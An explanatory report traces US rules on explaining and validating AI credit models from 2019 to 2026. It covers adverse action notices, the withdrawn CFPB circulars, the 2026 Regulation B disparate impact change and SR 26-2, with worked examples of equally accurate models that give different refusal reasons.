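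Jeffery Yong of the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, gave an international comparison in a personal capacity. He and a colleague had examined 19 policy documents on AI from 16 regional and national authorities and two international organisations. Supervisors had similar expectations about explainability for AI and for traditional models, but for AI they also expected disclosure to the people affected. US law already required part of this disclosure in lending, where a refused applicant had a right to be told the reasons whatever kind of model the lender used.

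### May 2022: the supervisors' answer

By 13 May 2022, when he opened a hearing on technology for regulatory compliance, Foster had taken the position that regulators "must be able to look under the hood" of financial businesses that use AI, and that algorithms must be explainable. In the House Committee on Financial Services' *Keeping Up with the Codes* (2022), his question about explainability concerned banks instead of borrowers. He said that bankers whose institutions failed in the financial crisis at least knew the formulas they had failed to satisfy, and asked what a regulator could tell a bank if a neural network predicted its failure.

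Foster had compared a bank facing closure to a borrower refused a loan. Melanie Hall, Montana's banking commissioner, answered as a model validator would, by checking predictions against outcomes. She said predictive technologies had forecast bank failures in her state during the crisis, and none had happened. She wanted regulators to feed actual outcomes back into their models. That would make the predictions more accurate, but it would not tell a bank facing closure what had led to the prediction.

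Kevin Greenfield, a deputy comptroller at the OCC, wrote in *Statement of Kevin Greenfield* (2022) that many AI tools would count as models under the 2011 guidance and that its key principles applied to them. ZestFinance had said in 2019 that lenders were waiting for this reassurance, although it came without the changes to testing methods that the company had proposed.

Greenfield listed explainability first among his key risks. He defined it as the extent to which people reasonably understand how AI reaches decisions and bank staff can explain the results. Without it, he said, managers may be unable to judge whether a model is conceptually sound or challenge it credibly. He also said poor explainability makes consumer protection law harder to follow, and gave the example of undetected bias in lending rather than an inaccurate adverse action notice. He asked banks for "appropriate levels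 of explainability" but did not say how to measure them.

The law made Foster's demand harder to meet for credit unions. Kelly Lay of the NCUA said that her agency had lost its authority to examine credit unions' outside suppliers two decades earlier. It could visit some suppliers with their consent, but could not make them correct faults. More than two-thirds of credit unions had less than $100 million in assets, and small ones generally lacked the expertise for sophisticated analysis. A small credit union that bought a lending model might be unable to examine it properly, and the NCUA could not make the supplier open it to inspection. The OCC, by contrast, could examine services that outside companies provided to its banks. Foster had introduced a bill to restore the NCUA's authority to examine suppliers.

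### Testing the explanation tools

The study that Koide had announced in May 2021 was meant to supply the missing evidence. FinRegLab and researchers from Stanford's Graduate School of Business planned to build their own lending models from nationally representative credit data and test how well various tools explained them. The models ranged from logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, to boosted trees, neural networks and combinations of several models. Each type had a simple and a complex version, so the researchers could see whether complexity made explanations worse.

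Koide's statement named six companies whose tools the team expected to test, including Zest AI, but the published study covered seven. The team also planned to test free tools, including surrogate models, which are simpler models that imitate a complex one. It set three tasks: showing supervisors that a model is sound, finding and reducing unequal effects on protected groups, and giving applicants the reasons for decisions. Some test data would imitate harsher economic conditions, such as those of 2009 and 2010, or a different mix of borrowers.

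The study, published in 2022, gave some support to both sides of the 2019 dispute. Some tools reliably identified inputs that drove a refusal, even in complex models, so using an opaque model did not automatically rule out an accurate notice. But no tool did best at every task, so a lender cannot assume that a tool good at finding unequal effects will also give applicants the right reasons. The study was also limited because the researchers built models to resemble those of lenders and used traditional credit data. Koide herself had noted that lenders often combine machine learning with newer data, such as bank account records.

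Agreement between tools is hard to score because two tools can measure different things about the same model and give different results without either being wrong. In that same monotonic model, recent inquiries ranked first or last depending on how the lender measured each factor. Shapley values put inquiries last, at 20 points, compared with 25 each for credit use and length of history.

Equally accurate models can also produce different reasons. Suppose a lender has the following records of 1,000 past borrowers, again invented:

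| Borrowers | Number | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Low credit use, long history | 700 | 35 |
| Heavy credit use, long history | 50 | 20 |
| Low credit use, short history | 50 | 20 |
| Heavy credit use, short history | 200 | 120 |

One model refuses everyone with heavy credit use, regardless of history, and another refuses everyone with a short history, regardless of credit use. Each would refuse 250 of these 1,000 borrowers, including 110 who repaid, and approve 55 who defaulted, so each would classify 835 correctly.

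A lender using either model will refuse an applicant with heavy credit use and a short credit history. The refusal notice must give credit use as the reason under the first model and length of history under the second. Each notice is accurate, since it names the factor the lender used. But if the applicant pays down her cards, a lender using the first model will approve her, while one using the second will still refuse her. No explanation tool can remove that difference, because it comes from the lender's choice of model.

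## 2022 to 2026: what happened to the notice rules and the model risk guidance

Thirteen days after the hearing of 13 May 2022, the CFPB told lenders that they cannot legally use a model whose refusals they cannot explain accurately. The bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025 under new leadership. In April 2026 it narrowed its rule against lending discrimination, and the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7. Throughout this period, lenders still had to give refused applicants specific reasons.

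### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

The bureau set out its position in two circulars, which are policy statements addressed to the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. The first, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), concerned lenders that cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal because their algorithms are too complex. The bureau said that the notice rules "apply equally to all credit decisions" and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. Stephen Hayes had told the Task Force a year earlier that such a lender should be very hesitant to use the model, but the bureau ruled out using it at all.

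In an endnote, the bureau addressed the explanation tools that witnesses had argued about since 2019. It wrote that post-hoc explanations "approximate models", so lenders must be able to check the approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This describes LIME and surrogate models well, but it fits the tree version of SHAP less well because that method calculates Shapley values from the lender's own model. The bureau did not define what makes an explanation accurate, and lenders still had no official rule for dividing the effect of an interaction between inputs.

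The CFPB's second circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), issued on 19 September, concerned lenders who know the real reason for a decision but give the applicant a vaguer one. Regulation B includes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons. The circular told lenders not to tick the closest item if the model had used something else. They had to change the form, or tick "other" and write in the actual reason.

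The bureau wrote that if a lender refuses someone because a model counted their profession against them, "insufficient projected income" would probably be an inadequate reason to give, even if the lender believes that profession affects future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods. The bureau cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

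The industry objected that this was more detail than the bureau's own forms contain, and Law360 ran an article titled *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*. The objection has some merit, since the reasons on the checklist are only a few words long and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted. But under Regulation B, a lender that considers only bank references already had to write "insufficient bank references", not the form's broader "insufficient credit references". The same reasoning supports the profession example, because the model scored the applicant's profession, not their income. The shopping example is more debatable, because the regulation does not specify how finely a lender must divide a factor.

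How a lender divides a factor can also change the ranking of the reasons. Suppose a model raises an applicant's estimated risk of default by 5 percentage points for heavy credit use, 3 for spending at pawn shops, 3 for spending at nightclubs and 2 for spending at casinos. If the lender lists each input separately, credit use comes first. If it groups the spending as "purchasing history", that group comes first, with 8 points. The bureau wanted the detailed reasons but did not say whether to rank the inputs before or after grouping them.

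### The withdrawal, and what still binds lenders

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). It gave three reasons. It would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the cost of compliance; it was cutting its enforcement to what statute requires, so it had less need for guidance; and it saw no strong reason to protect anyone who had relied on non-binding documents. It said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

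The bureau withdrew 67 documents, according to the National Consumer Law Center's page *Consumer Financial Protection Act*. The bureau wrote that many of its past interpretations conflicted with the statutes, and criticised a 2023 opinion on fees for account information as an example, so the page is not quite right that the bureau did not question the content of any of the documents. The bureau did not specifically criticise either circular on adverse action notices. Both circulars were still listed as withdrawn in *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, which the law firm Morgan Lewis last updated on 2 April 2026.

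The duty remained after the withdrawal because it comes from ECOA and Regulation B, not from the circulars, so a lender that cannot identify its principal reasons still cannot write a lawful notice. The CFPB had written in 2023 that circulars do not "impose any legal requirements on external parties".

Lenders lost the bureau's interpretation of how these rules apply to particular cases, such as an applicant refused because of their profession. A court could reach the same result from the commentary, but a lender can now argue for a different one without contradicting an official statement.

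Enforcement matters more, and the bureau promised to do less of it, though state attorneys general and the banking agencies also enforce consumer finance law, and applicants can sue under ECOA. But an applicant is poorly placed to bring a case about inaccurate reasons, because she sees only the letter, and a false reason can look as plausible as a true one. Finding the error requires someone who can run the model.

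### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On 22 April 2026 the bureau published a rule amending Regulation B, effective 21 July. Compliance Alliance's *Final Rule* (2026), which carries the bureau's summary, lists three subjects: disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Adverse action notices are not among them. According to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, the bureau also determined that the rule created no new information collection requirements.

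Disparate impact is liability for a neutral practice that burdens a protected group, whether or not the lender intended that effect. Regulation B had recognised it since 1977 as the "effects test". Under that test, a lender could defend a practice with a disproportionate effect by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful practice could reasonably meet the need just as well.

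The bureau now holds that ECOA does not provide for disparate impact liability. It reasoned that discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic does not refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* counters that Congress, courts and regulators had consistently taken the opposite view for 50 years, and ties the rule to an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

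Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether judges will agree with the bureau's reading. Four organisations challenged the rule in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Two of them, the consulting firm BLDS and the software company SolasAI, sell services for testing models for discrimination, so they stand to lose business if lenders stop testing.

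Lenders now have less reason to test their models for discriminatory effects. The used-car lender in Merrill's 2019 testimony had a model in which mileage and state together predicted race. Suppose that this model approved 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants, and that a second model with the same losses would approve 59 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants. Under the effects test, the lender had reason to search for the second model because its existence could make the first unlawful, but the new rule removes that reason under ECOA.

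Deliberate discrimination is still illegal, so a lender that chose mileage and state because they track race would break the law. A lender that has never tested its model does not know about this link, but one that tests, finds the link and keeps the model may later have to show that it did not keep the model because of the link. Testing used to protect lenders, but under the rule it may create a legal risk for some of them.

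Other laws still give lenders a reason to check for disparate impact. KPMG notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans but not car loans, so the used-car lender's exposure would depend on its state's laws. Some states are extending their rules on AI. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported in December that Colorado had expressly included loan servicing and debt collection in its definition of financial services.

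In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If such a record came in a consumer report that contributed to a refusal, the lender must tell the applicant which company supplied the report.

Even an accurate adverse action notice cannot replace the effects test, because a link with race appears only when someone compares many applicants.

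### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 model risk guidance on 17 April 2026, five days before the bureau published its rule. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, is 12 pages long, down from 21.

Hill had asked in 2019 how Congress could get the regulators to update SR 11-7. The agencies eventually updated it without legislation, and attributed the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The industry feedback included a request from the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which complained that supervisors interpreted the old guidance inconsistently and asked them to clarify how it applied to AI. Before the revision, the House committee's July 2024 staff report had offered only a loose definition of explainability, and a subcommittee had held another hearing on AI in finance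 in September 2025.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates | A "complex" method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories; excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules without such a theory |
| Banks | Those supervised by the Federal Reserve and OCC, scaled to size | Mainly those above $30 billion in assets, and smaller ones with significant model risk |
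| Harm from models | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
| Timing of checks | A review at least once a year | Validation usually before first use, then at intervals suited to the model |
| Documentation | Clear enough for someone unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate", with no such test |

The new definition still covers most of the models that worried the Task Force. A neural network that estimates the chance of default is a complex statistical method, and the agencies state that their principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. A four-line scorecard is harder to classify, because it may be based on statistics but only adds up points. A fixed rule of refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy would normally fall outside the definition. Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal in all three cases.

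A bank below the $30 billion line may still find the guidance relevant if it has many complex models, or if its business goes beyond ordinary community banking. A small bank that makes online loans across the country with a machine-learning model could meet either condition. In 2025, the OCC had already told community banks that the old guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

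The agencies also want each bank to spend the most effort on the models that matter most to it. They judge a model's importance by its purpose and its "exposure", which reflects, for example, the size of the loan portfolio it affects. If a bank considers a model immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material. A model used for a small credit card programme might count as immaterial, even though the bank must explain every refusal. But the agencies generally treat models that help meet regulatory requirements as riskier. A bank could reasonably include software that selects the reasons for adverse action notices in that category, if the software counts as a model.

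#### Validation and explainability

SR 26-2 keeps the three parts of validation and the principle of "effective challenge". But the agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it takes precautions such as limiting the model's use.

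The section on validation no longer mentions sensitivity analysis. The agencies dropped the advice that Merrill's company had criticised in 2019, but they did not endorse the methods the company had proposed instead.

The guidance mentions explainability only in the phrase "interpretability measures." The agencies write that, for some models, using these measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind it. This lets banks validate a neural network without a theory of why it works, but it makes explanation optional, because a bank could compare the network with another model without explaining any of its predictions.

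Such a comparison would not show an applicant why they were refused. The two equally accurate models described earlier would look equally good, even though they refuse the same person for different reasons. In 2022, Kevin Greenfield of the OCC linked explainability to consumer protection, but SR 26-2 does not.

According to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC rescinded some older material that bore on lending, namely its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring. The appendix to the 1997 guidance covered compliance as well as the safety of banks.

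#### Suppliers and the force of the guidance

The principles for models bought from outside suppliers have changed little. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods. The bank should still understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and monitor its results. It may have an outside party validate the model. These principles don't guarantee that the bank can freely run the supplier's model on altered applications, which it needs to do to check the reasons in its notices.

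SR 11-7 was never law, but SR 26-2 limits its own force further. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. If a bank never tested its explanation software, an examiner could not object merely because the bank had departed from SR 26-2, but could object to any inaccurate notices the software had produced.

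Commentators on the new guidance disagree partly over whether banks need more freedom or more direction. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* favours the guidance, arguing that SR 11-7 was designed to fight the risk of bad models, while SR 26-2 recognises the risk of not using models. The text gives this some support, since the agencies call continued use of models essential to banks' competitiveness. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI for themselves, especially those about agentic AI. The critical view is stronger on explainability, because SR 26-2 offers banks less detail on how good an explanation must be than Greenfield's statement, which was itself vague.

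### Generative AI and the examiners

The agencies left generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, out of SR 26-2 because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They told banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls such systems need. In a single loan application, the guidance therefore covers a boosted-tree model that scores the applicant but not a language model that summarises her bank statements or drafts her refusal letter. Regulation B still applies to the letter, and an explanation that names the wrong factor violates it even if it reads well.

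When it announced the guidance, the OCC said the three agencies would "in the near future" ask the public about model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. In June 2026, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. The request would not impose any rules. The agencies had already asked about explainability and adverse action notices in 2021, but the 2021 request led to no specific standard for either.

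Examiners asked banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising it in every routine bank examination, including how banks govern AI, what risks suppliers bring and whether staff can shut a system down. By November the OCC was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS.
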